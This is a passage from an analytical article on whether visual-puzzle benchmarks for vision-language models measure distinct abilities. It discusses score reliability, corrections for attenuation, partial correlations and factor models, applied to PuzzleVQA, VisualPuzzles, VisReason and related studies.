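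Difficulty could account for most of the gap. People average 91% on PuzzleVQA, while the median person scores 50% on the inductive items, a drop of 41 points compared with 46 for DeepSeek. The human comparison is rough because it sets one group's average against a different group's median, but people clearly score much lower on the inductive items too.

Whether items are generated from templates or taken from exams may also matter. All 2,000 PuzzleVQA items come from 20 templates. A model that has learned the hexagon template can solve it with any numbers, so the benchmark contains far fewer than 2,000 independent puzzles. A program can also produce unlimited practice items of the same kind. Exam puzzles vary more, but some may have a second defensible answer.

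Format is a third explanation. In the hexagon item, the solver reads a few printed numbers and picks another number. In VisualPuzzles, nearly all inductive items have pictures as options, so the solver must read those too. DeepSeek's errors fit this explanation. Most of its errors on VisualPuzzles were perceptual, but on PuzzleVQA the largest group (43.6%) was errors in representing the puzzle or finding its rule, again as classified mostly by the model itself.

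PuzzleVQA may also measure different things in different models. The original *PuzzleVQA* study gave models more and more of the solution: first a description of the picture, then the rule, then the step that applies the rule. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus could solve almost all the puzzles once they had the description and the rule, while LLaVA-13B and Gemini Pro improved most when they also got the final step. The same low score could therefore mean that one model has trouble finding the rule and another has trouble applying it, though the last hint nearly gives away the answer.

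Separating the explanations would take a new set of items, such as PuzzleVQA puzzles redrawn with pictures as options, or items from both benchmarks that people find equally hard. A difference in scores between the benchmarks is not evidence against convergent validity, because an easy and a hard arithmetic test can rank students in the same order. Convergent validity depends on whether models that do better on one benchmark also do better on the other, and checking that requires scores from many models. Jin and colleagues list both scores for only four: DeepSeek, GLM, o3 and o4-mini. All four are within six points of one another on PuzzleVQA, so their order there means little.

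### Testing whether categories differ

Campbell and Fiske's check for discriminant validity also needs scores from many models in every category. Benchmark papers often don't report such evidence. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of papers gave some evidence of validity, but only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so most of the puzzle benchmarks here are too recent to be in it.

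Noise makes these correlations hard to interpret, because unreliable scores can make two categories look more different than they are. The reliability of a category's scores is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences rather than luck. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their typical accuracy is $p$ and the category has $n$ items, the reliability is roughly

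$$\text{rel} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}.$$

Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between models, is 0.64 for 45 items if the models average about 50% accuracy and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If they instead average around 25% with a standard deviation of about 2 points, reliability falls to 0.09, and their ranking is mostly chance.

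Psychologists have a standard correction for this problem. If $r$ is the observed correlation between two categories, the estimated correlation between the underlying abilities is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}}.$$

Suppose movement and counting scores correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60. The corrected value is

$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.93.$$

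Two abilities that looked moderately related may be nearly the same. But if both categories had a reliability of 0.30, the same formula would give 2.0, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction therefore doesn't work for scores that are mostly noise. It also doesn't adjust for a shared format that makes two categories look alike.

In VisReason, the correlations between categories range from 0.44 to 0.97. The highest is between inductive and deductive reasoning, so those two scores give almost the same information about which models are better. This doesn't prove that both depend on one ability, because the models' overall scores range from 3.7% to 47.5%, and such a wide range raises nearly every correlation.

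VisReason notes that 3D-spatial reasoning, Sudoku and geolocation have lower correlations with other categories, and suggests that they depend on specialized abilities. The low correlations for 3D-spatial reasoning could easily be noise, because all but two of the 22 published model results are between 18% and 37%, which leaves little real variation to correlate. Noise is a much less likely explanation for geolocation, which has 200 items and scores from 0% to 76%. Knowledge of the world may well be a separate factor there.

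### Removing general model quality

Even reliable correlations may arise mainly because some models are better at everything. This may explain the correlation of 0.81 that Huang and colleagues found between VisFactor and MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions from academic subjects, since the two have little content in common. Huang and colleagues instead count the correlation as evidence of convergent validity.

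One remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two scores are related among models of equal general ability. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between two categories and $r_{1g}$ and $r_{2g}$ are their correlations with general ability, the partial correlation is

$$r_{12 \cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1g}\,r_{2g}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1g}^2)(1-r_{2g}^2)}}.$$

If two categories correlate at 0.66 with each other and at 0.80 with general ability, the result is only 0.06.

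*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this method to 45 models. It concerns documents rather than puzzles, but the same analysis would work for puzzle categories. After the adjustment, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09. Tasks from the same family still correlated at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.07 for tasks from different families. This difference is better evidence for the families than the overall drop, because unreliable scores could also produce low partial correlations but wouldn't normally make them higher within families.

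Huang and colleagues subtracted each model's average for VisFactor, which has a similar purpose, but the subtraction itself pushes correlations below zero. If $k$ tests are unrelated and have equal spread, their average correlation after subtraction is $-1/(k-1)$, or about −0.05 for 20 tests. This is close to the −0.06 they found between tests of different factors, which suggests that those tests have little in common beyond each model's general level of performance.

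Latent-factor models estimate the abilities and the noise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the basic version as

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ holds a model's scores, $f$ its unobserved abilities and $e$ the errors. The matrix $L$ contains the loadings, which say how strongly each score depends on each ability. If two movement tests and one counting test really measure two abilities, both movement tests should have high loadings on the same factor, and the counting test should have a much lower one.

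For language models, the largest factor is often partly a stand-in for model size. In one earlier analysis of 29 models, a factor labelled "comprehension" correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The thesis therefore proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities, which in turn influence scores, and which allows for measurement error. On a large set of text benchmarks, it fit the data better than an ordinary factor model and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws. Using it for visual puzzles would be harder because developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts.

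There seems to be no published factor analysis of the categories in MARVEL, MM-IQ or VisuLogic. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) comes closest. It looks for factors in how training on one visual task affects performance on others, and its tasks include RAVEN-FAIR, a corrected version of the RAVEN matrices. In a preliminary analysis, image captioning and question answering mostly shared one general factor. But the study includes only one set of matrices among many other tasks, so it can't show whether movement puzzles and counting puzzles require different abilities.

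### Unequal scores and independent abilities

Sule and colleagues found that models tested on puzzles in Turkish did much better on easier visual puzzles than on IQ-style questions. They say this suggests that recognizing visual patterns and discovering abstract rules are "independent of each other".

A model scoring higher on one ability than another doesn't show that the two are independent. They are independent if knowing a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. People also do better on PuzzleVQA (91%) than on MM-IQ (51%), but that gap doesn't show that the two depend on unrelated abilities in people.

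The study's own results suggest the opposite. These are the scores of the four models with no extra training on puzzles. BİLSEM is a set of preparation questions for Turkey's schools for gifted students.

| Model | PuzzleVQA | BİLSEM | VisualPuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 60% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 24% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 28% | 22% |

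Across four models, PuzzleVQA scores correlate at about 0.97 with BİLSEM and 0.91 with VisualPuzzles. Four models are far too few to establish a relationship, and the difference between strong and weak models probably accounts for most of the correlation. Still, if the benchmarks measured independent abilities, the correlations should be near zero.

The study also gives no separate scores for MM-IQ, its largest source of IQ-style questions. For most models, the overall score is close to the plain average of the other three sources. For the best trained model, that average is 40.2%, but the study reports 48.8%, so the reported rise from 24.7% may compare two different kinds of average.

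If practice on one kind of puzzle improved only that kind, it would be better evidence of separate abilities, but the results are mixed. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on PuzzleVQA alone raised its PuzzleVQA score from 34% to 52% and its VisualPuzzles score from 16% to 34%, but left BİLSEM at 24%. Adding MM-IQ to the training raised PuzzleVQA to 72% but lowered VisualPuzzles to 22%. As far as their description shows, Sule and colleagues split PuzzleVQA into training and test items without reserving any of its 20 templates for the test, so the model may have been trained and tested on the same templates. Testing it on templates left out of training would show whether it had learned to find rules or only to recognize familiar templates.
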